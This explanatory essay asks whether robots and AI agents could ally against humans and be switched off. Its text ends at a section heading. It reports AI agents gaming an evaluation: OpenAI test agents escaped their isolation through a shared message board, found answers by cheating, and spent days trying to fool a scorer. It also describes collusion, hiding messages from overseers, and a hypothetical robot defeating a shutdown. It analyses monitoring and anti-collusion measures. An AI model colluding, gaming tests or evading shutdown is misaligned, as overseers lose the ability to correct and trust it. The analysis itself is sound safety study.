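# Could robots form alliances against humans, and could their independence be switched off?

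## What is feared, and what do the words mean?

A robot is a machine with a body that senses its surroundings and acts on them. For decades most robots repeated movements that engineers had programmed. Many newer ones choose some of their own actions, and companies have begun to direct robots with the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) used in chatbots. This has revived an old worry that robots able to reason for themselves might agree to act together against people.

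The usual reply is that engineers build a robot's independence into it and people can turn it off. Critics object that a machine capable enough to be dangerous may not stay under such simple control, because it could work around the switch or people could depend on it too much to use the switch. Some of the disagreement comes from ambiguous words. "Independent" can mean independent of human instruction or of other machines, and "switched off" can mean stopped altogether or left with fewer choices.

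### From Butler to Turing

The worry is older than the computer. Samuel Butler, an English writer who spent four years in New Zealand, obtained Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after arriving there, according to the history *Babbage Meets Darwin*. On 13 June 1863 the Christchurch newspaper The Press printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pseudonym Cellarius. Butler argued that people were creating their own successors, and that each improvement gave machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would do for them what intellect had done for humanity.

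Butler's machines gain supremacy without plotting, because more and more people spend their lives tending them. He expected the machines to treat people about as kindly as people treat horses and dogs, since they would need people to feed, repair and build them. His remedy was to destroy every machine at once, though it is hard to tell how much of this is irony. He wrote that if anyone called this impossible, that would prove human servitude had begun. So by 1863 Butler had already raised the objection that people might depend on machines too much to switch them off, even if the machines did nothing to prevent it.

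The word "robot" comes from a play about a robot revolt, *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*), published in 1920. The Czech playwright Karel Čapek used it for artificial workers in human form. Loh and Loh, two philosophers of technology, trace it to the Czech *robota*, meaning work, hard labour or forced labour, and describe the idea of the robot as an artificial slave as central to later robotics. In the play, the robots rise together and kill nearly everyone. The factory's director wants to build robots of different nations, with different languages, so that they can never unite again, but he thinks of this too late.

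Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, said in a BBC broadcast in May 1951 that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He supposed only for the sake of argument that switching them off would work. In another talk from about that time, he imagined machines that would "converse with each other to sharpen their wits", and he expected such machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. How seriously he meant any of this is open to dispute. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, who wrote *Mocking AI Panic* for IEEE Spectrum, thinks that Turing, like Butler, was making fun of the fear of runaway machines, though she finds some common sense in his remark about turning off the power.

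### The fear today

In February 2026 Włodzisław Duch, a professor at Nicolaus Copernicus University in Poland, warned that a "society of agents" in the physical world could in future become really dangerous. Agents are AI programs that pursue a task over many steps without a person approving each one. Geekweek's *Boty AI nie potrzebują ludzi. Zjednoczyły się online i opracowują strategie* (roughly, "AI bots don't need people. They have united online and are working out strategies") draws on an interview he gave to the Polish Press Agency. Duch says that when several agents exchange messages, social customs and conventions emerge among them. Geekweek's example is Moltbook, an online forum where bots hold the discussions. In many cases, Duch adds, researchers do not understand what happens inside these systems and cannot predict what they will do. He also says that the Chinese are training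 agents to control robots on an enormous scale, and that many of those robots may reach the market in 2026. The article's speculation about robots founding their own country is Geekweek's, not Duch's.

Duch is right that China is making a large effort. In *Embodied AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025) report a belief in Beijing that true dominance in AI will come from systems that can operate autonomously in the physical world. It is less clear how soon such robots will be good at much, because training data is scarce. Rai explains in *China sends robots into the world to learn how to be human* that the developers of language models had plenty of data, while hardly any exists for lessons such as holding an egg without breaking it. Companies agree that they need tens of millions of hours of such data. A Goldman Sachs analyst whom Rai quotes estimates that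 the leading companies have around 500,000 hours, at most a twentieth of what they need. Companies can still sell robots this year, but the shortage limits what those robots can do in people's homes.

The Moltbook forum is also weaker evidence than it looks. Polskie Radio reports that Szczęsny, another Pole, thinks people should treat human-sounding language as a feature of these tools and not as a sign of a mind. He points out that some agent set-ups instruct the system to regard its user as "your human" and to define an "identity" early on. If an agent with that template writes about its identity on the forum, the template explains much of what it writes. This is a reason not to read loyalty or resentment into the posts. It does less to weaken Duch's worry about behaviour, because a robot with no inner life could still take part in something harmful.

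In the United States, the same fear centres on the word "swarm", which spread after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"?* defines a swarm as a group of AIs that work together towards a shared goal, which may be harmless, such as retrieving hospital records. The experts CBS consulted disagree about the danger. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains cybersecurity staff, is confident that people can keep control, and wants rules on who has access to AI and what they do with it. Matt Chessen of the research organisation RAND thinks swarms can already do more than people can monitor and supervise.

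### How widely people share it

People may fear a robot's independence itself, or only what films have taught them to expect of it. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) tested the first possibility. They showed participants in the United States a video of robots performing various tasks. They told one group that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and the other that the robots could only follow commands. They then measured how much participants saw robots as a "realistic" threat to jobs, resources and safety, and as a threat to human identity and distinctiveness.

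People in the first group rated robots in general, not just the ones on the screen, as significantly more threatening on both counts. They also had more negative attitudes to robots and opposed robotics research more. Both kinds of threat helped to explain the difference in attitudes, and the realistic kind was often the stronger factor. The more threatening description combined acting autonomously with being able to disobey. A robot can easily have one of these properties without the other, and the experiment cannot show which one caused the effect.

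Polls show that many people fear AI will harm humans on its own, but more fear that people will use it to do harm. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous agents doing it. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults, most people worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more worried about people using it against others.

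An even larger share of people, about eight in ten, wanted AI kept under human control in an Associated Press-NORC poll covered by Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Americans across party lines want AI kept under human control* reports that they called it extremely or very important for the government to ensure this. One respondent, a truck driver from Minnesota, brought up *The Terminator*, in which he said the robots "came back and killed everybody". His own first concern about AI was losing his job.

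### From language model to robot

The current fear is mostly about language models, which are programs that take a stretch of text and calculate what is likely to come next. Developers train a model on a vast quantity of writing, adjusting the numbers inside it to improve its predictions, and then train it further to follow instructions. On its own, the model only produces text.

A model becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools and runs it in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write the next command. This repeats until the AI judges the task complete, according to Pursuit's *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI*. The Wire China's *China's AI Agents Arrive* (2025) distinguishes a chatbot, which responds to a request, from an agent, which breaks a complex task into steps and completes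 them.

To direct a robot, the loop needs different inputs and outputs. The model receives camera images and sensor readings, then chooses a movement or a ready-made skill such as grasping a cup. A faster control program turns that choice into signals for the motors. The model may run on a computer inside the robot or in a distant data centre reached over a network. An agent that writes excellent software may still direct a robot badly, because language models learn from depictions of the world, whereas human intelligence, as CSET's *China's Embodied AI* stresses, learns from a body's interactions with its environment.

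A robot can also have some autonomy without a language model. *The Burden of Embodied Autonomy*, a paper on the ethics of robots, classifies even simple robot vacuum cleaners as autonomous, because they make limited decisions based on what they perceive and their internal states instead of following a fixed sequence.

### Independent of whom, and switched off how?

A robot vacuum cleaner is independent in the sense that nobody tells it where to turn. The independent reasoning that people fear is a stronger form of this, in which a robot works out what to do without step-by-step human instruction. A robot can reason independently and still obey, as when it plans its own route to a goal its owner chose.

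Robots that are independent of humans may not be independent of each other. Two robots may both plan without human help and still reach the same conclusion because copies of one model direct them both. David Scott Krueger, an AI safety researcher who spoke to CBS News, compares a swarm to a colony of bees, which it may be better to think of as "one single mind". If that comparison is right, a thousand robots running one model would not be separate parties, and could act alike without negotiating.

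The kind of alliance people fear is one in which several machines knowingly coordinate towards a shared goal that the people in charge of them have not approved. Robots that cooperate on an approved task are not an alliance in this sense, and neither are robots that make the same mistake at the same moment, however much damage they do. Collusion is a wider term for any coordination between AI systems that breaks the rules or goes against the purposes people set for them. It can be tacit. For example, two shops' pricing programs may each learn that undercutting the other reduces profits, and keep prices high without exchanging a message.

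"Switched off" can mean stopping a machine or limiting its autonomy. An off switch is any means of stopping a machine altogether, from a button on its body to a command that ends a process in a data centre. An autonomy limit leaves the machine running but takes away its freedom to choose or to act without approval. People who reply that "their independence can be turned off" usually mean an autonomy limit, but others often picture a plug being pulled out of a wall.

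An off switch works only if someone is willing to use it. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots* describes an experiment in which a small robot called Nao begged 43 people not to switch it off. Thirteen left it on, and the other thirty took twice as long on average to switch it off as people whose robot had kept quiet.

Suppose a family owns a robot vacuum cleaner and a wheeled robot that tidies the kitchen with its arm. The same company made both, and one model in its data centre controls them. The family has asked for a clean house by seven in the morning. At ten in the evening the father, tired of the noise, turns off the vacuum cleaner with its power button and goes to bed. The kitchen robot's camera shows the vacuum cleaner idle on a dirty floor, and the model, still working on its task, uses the arm to press the button again.

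Only one model was reasoning, and the vacuum cleaner took no part in the decision, so the model had no other model to ally with. To the father, this could still look like two robots siding against him. The word "alliance" would come much closer to fitting if the two machines had run on separate models from different makers and the vacuum cleaner had sent a message asking for help.

The father's button worked as designed. It stopped one robot, but the reasoning continued elsewhere and could still use the other robot. To stop everything, he would have had to shut down both robots or cut off the company's service. He could instead have chosen an autonomy limit, a rule that no robot may start another without a person's approval, which would have kept the night quiet and still got the dishes cleaned. Such a rule is only as reliable as whatever enforces it. If it is just an instruction to the model,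 it depends on the model's compliance. Some theorists argue that a capable machine has reason to keep itself running whatever its goal, and if they are right, that compliance is in doubt.

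## Why would machines side with each other against people?

A machine with reason to keep itself running would not automatically have reason to help another machine. People who fear an alliance need a longer argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. Machines that can reason find their own means to the goals people give them.
2. Those means, and sometimes the goals that training leaves in a machine, can differ from what its makers intended.
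3. Several machines may then share an interest that conflicts with people's wishes, such as staying in operation.
4. The machines can communicate, or can predict one another well enough to act together without communicating.
5. So they may unite against the people who stand in their way.

All four premises could be true and the machines might still not unite. The citizens of a dictatorship may all want the dictator gone and talk to each other every day, yet not revolt for thirty years because whoever moves first goes to prison. The argument also needs each machine to expect to do better by joining than by staying out or reporting the others. People often leave this premise unstated, though most of the serious disagreement is about it.

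### Reasoning without goals

Better reasoning helps a machine find its own ways to reach a goal and predict what other machines will do. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein calls the ability to anticipate others' decisions and plan around them "strategic reasoning." He treats this as separate from having goals that conflict with people's, and he analyzes only machines that have both, along with roughly human levels of power.

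Being able to plan is different from having lasting goals. A chess program can out-plan any human player, but it has no goal that outlasts the game. A thousand chess programs on one network would have no reason to conspire, and making them better at chess would not give them one.

Goldstein thinks that training could give machines goals that conflict with people's. Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding some behaviour rather than writing a goal into it, and the rewards may not match what they want. A cleaning robot rewarded whenever its camera sees no dirt might learn to cover crumbs with a rug. Even a goal that suits the training environment may lead to different behaviour in a new one.

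In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) criticises the habit of picturing AI as a mind with goals and traces it to an idealised model of human decision-makers. In later online comments, he describes intelligence as a property, like the capacity to solve problems, rather than a thing like a mind. He points out that developers optimise language models for a simple prediction task, and that these models can simulate agents without fitting the usual picture of an agent.

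This is a fair point about a language model on its own. It is weaker when the model directs an agent or a robot, because the whole system then works towards a goal, though only until the task is done. Two robots with unfinished tasks could share an interest in staying switched on long enough to finish them. That interest is much weaker than a lasting wish to be free of people, and arguments that robots would form an alliance usually depend on something closer to that wish.

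### Karnofsky's army of copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has described what could happen if machines united, but he deliberately leaves aside why they would. He asks readers to imagine that, for some strange reason, people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity.

The systems in Karnofsky's scenario are no smarter than capable humans, but there are a great many of them. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever had just trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Karnofsky estimates that this is 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population and over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves.

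People could try to unplug the servers. Karnofsky expects this to hinder the machines but not stop them, because they could use persuasion, payment or threats to get people to rent servers for them, or keep running on a company's own computers while appearing to do ordinary work. Robots would give them physical force. If people had already put AI in charge of drones and other military equipment, the machines could use that equipment to defend a site. They could also get people to help them manufacture robots with a hidden way for the machines to take control of them.

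Karnofsky doubts that a balance of power between companies would help. If every company's AI systems took the same side, only the total strength of machines against people would matter.

He makes a good case that an alliance of machines would be dangerous even if none were smarter than a human, but he assumes that they would form one. He imagines the machines mostly behaving well while they wait for an opportunity, with scattered incidents along the way, like a discontented population before a revolution. This makes the scenario hard to test, because years of good behaviour would be about as consistent with it as with harmless machines.

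To keep itself running, software that got rid of people would also need robots to operate power stations, move fuel and replace worn-out parts. Today's robots are far from able to do this. Without capable robots, the software would have to keep people and force them to do the work. The machines Samuel Butler imagined in 1863 also depended on people for their upkeep.

### Why rivals might cooperate

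The online essay *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* tries to supply the reason Karnofsky leaves out. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human abilities, and a "misaligned" system is one whose goals conflict with people's. The essay replies to people who hope to play such machines off against each other. They think machines whose goals conflict with ours will probably also have goals that conflict with one another's, and so will have no loyalty to each other.

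The essay argues that the powerful often exploit the weak together even while hating each other, as oligarchs do within a country and as colonial powers did abroad despite a long history of bloodshed between them. It attributes this to how much and how often the parties communicate. In its main example, a clever member of a tribe offers to help one colonising nation trap its rival in return for protection. The offer is good, but between his meetings with that nation, its representatives meet the rival many times and use his offer in their own bargaining. Eventually the rival makes a better offer, and the two nations conspire against him.

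Machines could have a similar advantage over people. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) guesses that AI systems will exchange internal representations directly instead of reducing a complicated concept to a word. It also expects them to settle in seconds some negotiations that people now avoid because they take too long, such as getting permission to use a picture. Drexler agrees that such communication has strong advantages. He thinks other AI systems could probably interpret the messages for people, but that relying on this would be unwise.

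However, weaker groups can benefit from playing stronger powers off against each other, for as long as those powers stay rivals. Britain and France spent much of the eighteenth century courting and arming indigenous nations in North America against each other, and some of those nations did well out of the rivalry. Their position became much worse when France lost and they had no rival power to turn to.

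Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned about AI for more than two decades, thinks sufficiently capable machines would not need to negotiate. In one of his examples, people ask one machine to design something and another to check the design for tricks. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer commits itself to giving half the universe to any checker that lets a dangerous design through. If the checker can verify this commitment by reasoning about the designer's program, it has reason to approve the design. People cannot join such a deal because they cannot reason reliably about the program.

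Even machines that are enemies might agree to escape human control together and then toss a coin for the world. Suppose each machine values getting its own way at 1 and anything else at 0. If people stop both machines, each gets 0. If they escape and toss the coin, each can expect 0.5, so both prefer the deal. The exception is a pair of perfect enemies, each of which values the other's victory at −1. For them the coin toss is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, no better than being stopped. Machines that merely have different goals are not perfect enemies, and Yudkowsky doubts that anyone knows how to build a pair that are.

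The arithmetic doesn't explain how two machines would come to trust the coin toss. Yudkowsky's answer depends on one machine being able to verify what another will do, which would be hard for current systems. Goldstein describes AI systems as famously uninterpretable, because their plans emerge from training and nobody writes them down. A machine could overcome this if it were much better than people at reading such systems, but if it were only as good as people, it would have to guess what its partner would do, as they do.

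### When collusion breaks down

Drexler agrees that AI systems might try to collude, but he argues that they would not necessarily succeed. He lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six opposite ones that disrupt it, and repeats them in his later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

| | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Number of machines that must take part | Small | Large |
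| Effect of a defector | The plan works without everyone | One defector ruins it |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals |
| Communication | Any machine can reach any other | A few limited channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, with actions the others can observe | One-off and hard to observe |
| Knowledge | Everyone knows the circumstances above | Machines lack shared knowledge of what matters |

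Setting up what the right-hand column describes need not take much extra effort, according to *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, because engineers have other reasons to want most of it. To get good answers, they would have several different systems propose solutions and several others look for faults, and any one of those checking could expose a deception. To get stable results, they would use fixed models that start each problem with no memory of the last. People would choose between the plans, and separate systems would carry them out in small steps and monitor the work.

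Goldstein reaches a similar conclusion from the study of war. A mob of twenty can overpower a man with six bullets, but only if its members coordinate, since nobody wants to be among the first six to attack. He suggests building AI systems on many different architectures, so that they think differently and find it harder to act together.

Yudkowsky and Drexler have argued about this. Yudkowsky wrote that if twenty machines much smarter than you could all do better by cooperating, it takes some hubris to imagine that you can get them to betray each other. Drexler replied that this argument was not relevant to his proposal, and that dismissing promising approaches "calls for something like a theorem". Yudkowsky said there would be no formal proof. He allowed that people might keep relatively weak systems from cooperating, but asked what good this would do if someone built stronger systems six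 months later.

Drexler answered that systems Yudkowsky called weak could still excel at limited tasks such as engineering design and testing defences. People could use them to put strong defences in place first, and the stronger systems could then plan anything "but with limited effect". Yudkowsky remained sceptical and thought it safer to build a system that thinks about a single engineering problem than a group of systems that spy on each other, since those systems would have to get good at thinking about deception.

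Drexler and Yudkowsky are partly talking about different machines. Drexler needs to show only that engineers can build some useful set of systems that will not collude. Yudkowsky's objection gets stronger as machines become better at predicting each other, and it may well be right about machines far beyond human ability. Drexler's argument is stronger for machines that people can still test, because engineers can arrange and check each of his conditions. But companies may not bother to do so, and robots that all run one model and share one network have the similarity and communication that make collusion easier.

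Drexler was also writing about systems that answer questions, and some of his conditions are harder to meet with robots. An engineer can give a question-answering system one problem, take the answer and wipe its memory. A robot in a warehouse makes thousands of decisions in a row, in full view of the other robots. Even with no network connection, it could signal to them by where it leaves a box. Diversity and sensitivity to defectors are the conditions that carry over best.

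### Rival owners and human allies

Some of this diversity may arise without planning because different companies own the robots. A city might have delivery robots from one company, security robots from a second and cleaning robots from a third. Each company wants its machines to serve the company's interests and has reason to watch them, probably with the help of other AI.

To make a pact with a competitor's machine, a machine would have to show that it could be trusted, perhaps by opening its program or its messages to inspection. Its owner could then inspect them too. If machines conspire by email, for example, an overseer can read the mailbox or send messages while posing as another machine. So whatever helps machines trust each other may also help people supervise them, although a machine might evade supervision by hiding messages inside ordinary text. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned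 AGIs Allying Against Humans* predicts that very capable systems will do this through subtle changes of phrasing that people would not notice.

Alliances may not simply set machines against humans either. A commenter on that essay argues that AI systems whose goals partly match people's would ally around human interests, and that the rest might then be forced to form an opposing alliance. The commenter compares this to the Axis powers in the Second World War, which would probably have fought each other if they had won.

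One group of machines siding with people would be enough to expose all the others. People can offer such a group courts, contracts and a record of keeping some of their promises, whereas machines that plan to seize power by lying and breaking the law have little reason to trust each other. Revolutionaries often turn on one another after they win, partly because they have destroyed the institutions that would have held them to their agreements.

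But people might offer too little, or offer it too late. They would also have to judge whether an accusation is true. If one machine reports that another has hidden a flaw in a chip design, and the other says the first is lying, people may not understand chips well enough to tell which is right. Humans can also help either side. Karnofsky's machines rely on people to rent their servers, so some of the most important members of his machine alliance are human.

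### Why a deal with people might fail

Goldstein asks why machines and people in conflict would fight rather than settle. He starts from a standard model of war, in which two sides compete for a pot of resources and fighting destroys part of it. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and a war would destroy 20% of the pot, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of it from fighting. Any split that gives both sides more than 40% is better for both than war, which is why most conflicts end without war.

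A deal becomes impossible if the two sides disagree too much about who would win. For example, machines might put their own chance of winning at 80% while people put the machines' chance at only 30%. If war would destroy the same 20% of the pot, the machines would accept no less than 64% of it and people no less than 56%, which adds up to more than there is. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely because people find it hard to measure what AI systems can do, and no earlier war between the two would give either side a guide. People who assume that AI will always be docile may not see that there is anything to negotiate.

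The sides must also trust each other to keep the deal. AI systems are improving quickly, so a machine that accepts a modest share today may be able to demand far more in two years. People who foresee this have reason to act while they are still stronger. The machines can foresee that too and may strike first. Goldstein compares this to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which aimed to prevent Iraq from becoming a nuclear power.

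An off switch is particularly hard to bargain over because it is a source of power. A machine that accepts one becomes weaker and less able to hold people to whatever they promised in return. People who give up the switch face the same problem. Most disputes leave room to split the difference, but Goldstein expects compromise on this one to be unusually difficult.

Goldstein also worries that a war between people and AI would be hard to limit. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's civilians or cities because both sides have them, but AI systems may have neither. He suggests that if AI systems had physical bodies, as robots do, both sides would have something to lose to weapons and might find it a little easier to agree on limits.

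He assumes conflicting goals, so his analysis does not show that a war is likely from where we are now. It does suggest why a machine with such goals might prefer other machines to people as partners. But much of the same distrust would exist between machines. If one member of an alliance received better upgrades than the others, it could break its promises after the victory, and the others would know this before they joined.

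### What joining would cost

In an invented example, a hundred warehouse robots, each directed by a different model, could act together to prevent their owner from shutting the warehouse down. Measured by its own goals, each robot gains 50 points if the plan succeeds and loses 100 if it fails, because the owner then scraps the robot and deletes its model. A robot that reports the plan gets 5 points for certain.

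If *p* is the probability of success, joining is worth 50*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 150*p* − 100. This is more than 5 only if *p* is above 0.7, so a robot should join only if it thinks the chance of success is above 70%. The owner can raise this threshold to 80% by offering a reward of 20 points for reporting.

A plan with many members is also hard to keep secret. Suppose each robot has a 1% chance of reporting it, perhaps because of a quirk in its training, and decides independently of the others. With 100 robots, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 700, it is about 0.1%.

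Even if a leak were the only thing that could go wrong, a 37% chance of success is far below the 70% that a robot needs, so no robot that did this sum would join. With these numbers, the alliance stops being worth joining at about 35 members. Ten robots could keep the secret 90% of the time but might not be able to hold the warehouse. An alliance of independent machines therefore has to be large enough to win and small enough to stay hidden, and there may be no size that meets both conditions.

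The calculation behind this protection assumes that the owner will act on a single report, in line with Drexler's condition that one defector ruins the plan. If the owner dismissed lone reports as false alarms and acted only after ten, 700 robots would have about an 83% chance of avoiding intervention. The calculation also assumes that the robots care about the reward or the penalty. A robot whose goals gave it no reason to mind deletion would be harder to deter, though it would also have less reason to join a plan against being shut down.

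### When the members are copies

The result changes if one model directs every robot. When each robot decided separately, the small chances of a report added up. If all 700 run the same model and decide alike, they in effect make one decision, with a 1% chance of going against the plan. The plan then stays secret 99% of the time, whether there are 100 robots or 700. That is well above 70%, so joining the plan makes sense, although it did not for independent robots.

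The chance of keeping the secret depends on the number of separate decisions, which can be much smaller than the number of robots. If seven different models each directed 100 of the 700 robots, and all the robots in a group made the same decision, the secret would be kept 93% of the time. With these numbers, buying robots from seven companies would add little protection, and even less if all seven had licensed the same model.

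Robots may be more dangerous if they reason independently of people, but being independent of each other as well makes it harder for them to conspire. In the popular image of a robot uprising, thousands of separate minds all reach the same conclusion and keep quiet about it. Thousands of copies of one model could do this far more easily.

In practice, copies of a model do not always make the same decision. One robot may have spent the day in the loading bay and another beside the owner's office, so their copies receive different information. Language models also usually generate words with some randomness, so two copies can respond differently even to the same input. The real figure for a fleet of copies would lie somewhere between 0.1% and 99%, and only testing could show where.

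*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that the problem would eventually extend beyond copies. According to the paper, poor thinkers make different mistakes, but thinkers become more alike as they improve because any goal and situation has a best action to find. Very capable machines from different makers could then predict each other as well as copies can, and conspire without communicating.

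This is possible, but better reasoning does not give two machines the same information or the same goals. Two excellent chess players often cannot predict each other's next move. Even if a machine could predict perfectly that the other would keep quiet, that would not give it a reason to keep quiet too if it would gain more by reporting. It would have to believe that the two choices are linked, so that if it reports, the other will too. That belief is reasonable about an exact copy in the same situation, but much more doubtful about a competitor's product.

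The owner of a fleet of copies can take some precautions. When ten copies vouch for each other, the owner can count them as one witness. The owner can also deny the robots a common clock, which makes it harder for them to time a joint move. Another precaution is to restart one copy from a saved state and test repeatedly whether it would report a plan, since its behavior is good evidence of how the others would behave. If the developers can train the model to report 99% of the time, its copies will be very poor conspirators, however many there are.

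## Have AI systems ever banded together on their own?

Machines have already acted together in ways that alarmed people, so past incidents can partly answer this question. Stories about them tend to spread faster than the details of who set the machines up. Those details matter because if a person ordered the machines to band together, that person's decision mostly explains what happened.

### The Shanghai walkout

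One night in August 2024, a surveillance camera in a Shanghai showroom filmed a small robot called Erbai approaching several bigger robots. Erbai asked one if it was working overtime. The bigger robot answered that it never got off work and had no home, and Erbai invited it to come along. Two robots followed at first. Erbai kept repeating "Go home", and soon twelve were following it.

Many people took the video for a hoax until the companies involved confirmed it. Gulf News' *Caught on video* reports that the company behind Erbai had obtained permission from the Shanghai company to abduct its robots. Erbai then received an order to persuade the other robots to leave. Latin Times' *AI-Powered Robot Leads Uprising* also describes a test with the showroom owner's consent, in which Erbai acted autonomously once the test began.

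The accounts conflict on several other points. Deccan Herald's *AI robot kidnaps 12 bots from showroom in China* reports that Erbai's manufacturer called the whole scene a staged test, while Gulf News reports that the companies denied scripting it. Feng's *Video of a robot leading a mass escape stokes laughs and fears* identifies the manufacturer as Hangzhou Erbai Intelligent Technology, but Gulf News names Unitree, a different robot company. It is also unclear whether the robots left the building. The video's creator has said that the door was not connected to the network, so Erbai could not open it.

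The most important conflict between the accounts is about access. To move the bigger robots, Erbai needed their operating protocol and permission to use it. The Shanghai company reportedly did not expect Erbai to get these, but the video's creator described them as part of the arrangement. In both versions, "Go home" was a command word, and the twelve robots carried out a command from a machine that had permission to give it. They may have responded automatically, as a television does to a remote control. The companies could have tested whether the conversation influenced the robots by having Erbai talk without the permissions, or give the command without talking.

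People planned the walkout, and there is no sign that the twelve robots knew what they were joining, so it was not an alliance. It did expose a security problem, because one company's robots obeyed another company's. An intruder could exploit that weakness even if the robots had no motive of their own.

### Moltbook

Moltbook is harder to judge. People set up the agents and connected them to a forum made for agents to talk to each other, so it is no surprise that they gathered there. The content of their posts alarmed readers.

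If an agent posts that bots should stop obeying their humans, its owner may have told it to write that. The set-up template may have prompted the post, as Szczęsny pointed out about posts on identity. The model may be imitating the many stories about rebellious robots in its training text, or it may really tend to disobey. The post could read the same in each case.

To tell them apart, a researcher would need to see what the owner instructed, what the agent wrote while deciding to post, and, most importantly, what it did afterwards. An agent that posts a manifesto and then goes back to sorting its owner's email has not joined an alliance. Without that record, Moltbook shows only that agents can write as if they were forming an alliance, which any language model can do when asked.

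### A test that many agents could not pass

Outsiders did get to see much of that record for the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do.

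OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent received a piece of software and a specific flaw in it, and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of data. From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 95% of the agents that joined the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI called "highly-persistent" and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its filters against cyber misuse switched off for the test.

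ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible, because nobody could retrieve the data by using the specified flaw. This was an accident, since it is often hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is usable. An agent with an impossible task had nobody to report the problem to and several days to keep trying. The agents that started looking for a way to cheat were usually the ones in this position.

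The isolation failed because the agents shared a service where they could leave each other messages. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one wrote in its chain of thought. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

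There were other message boards, including at least one earlier that week. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to improvise such boards since at least May. Agents from other companies have reportedly done the same.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any of the tasks. Handing it in would have earned a perfect score, because OpenAI did not check how they had found it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they wrongly concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. They spent most of the next few days trying to fool that scorer.

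### Managers, recruiters and volunteers

The next morning, another agent with the same impossible task found the board. This agent had a much larger budget, so it could work for longer, and the agent that had started the board sent it a file of notes and handed over the work. The newcomer became a kind of manager, sending hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to the newcomer.

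The agents also developed rules under which an agent could own a shared resource, place a hold on it or veto a plan. In one case, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated, because only the owner was supposed to make changes. It looked up what the team had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown, heard no veto and restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked it.

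Other attempts went worse. One agent gave the rest about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and took their silence as consent. Others ignored holds or overwrote each other's work. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them. However, at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

Some experiments could help the group only if an agent risked its own task. For example, the agents were trying to find out what the scorer did after an agent submitted its answer. The submitting agent would have stopped running by then, so it could arrange for the information to reach the board but would never benefit from it. The manager appointed recruiters to find agents that were nearly out of budget and persuade them to run such experiments.

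Many of these agents reasoned that they had little to lose. An agent that had already seen the right answer called itself "poisoned", because it expected the scorer to fail it whatever it did next. One poisoned agent received permission to go ahead with an experiment if it accepted "permadeath". This meant losing any chance of finishing the task, which is less sinister than it sounds, although finishing the task was the only thing people had asked the agent to do. CBS News quotes a software engineer who found the agents' language "very hivemind/cult like".

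Some agents were reluctant. One promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another argued that the result would "save hundreds" and pressed it to keep its promise. It eventually wrote that it would, but it is unclear whether it did. An agent with a very large budget left also hesitated, then decided that its own prospects were probably close to zero anyway. The agent that had first proposed the experiments on the scorer prepared one itself, weighed the risk to its own task against the small benefit, and cancelled it minutes before submitting.

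An agent that is no worse off for losing its run has little reason not to volunteer, but if it cared only about its own score, it would have no reason to help others with theirs. Wijk and colleagues found that most agents shared discoveries freely, with no clear benefit to their own task, and that explicit trades of favours were rare. They also saw no agents benefiting from the group's work without contributing, which is what usually makes large human projects difficult.

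### Why seven hundred joined the attack

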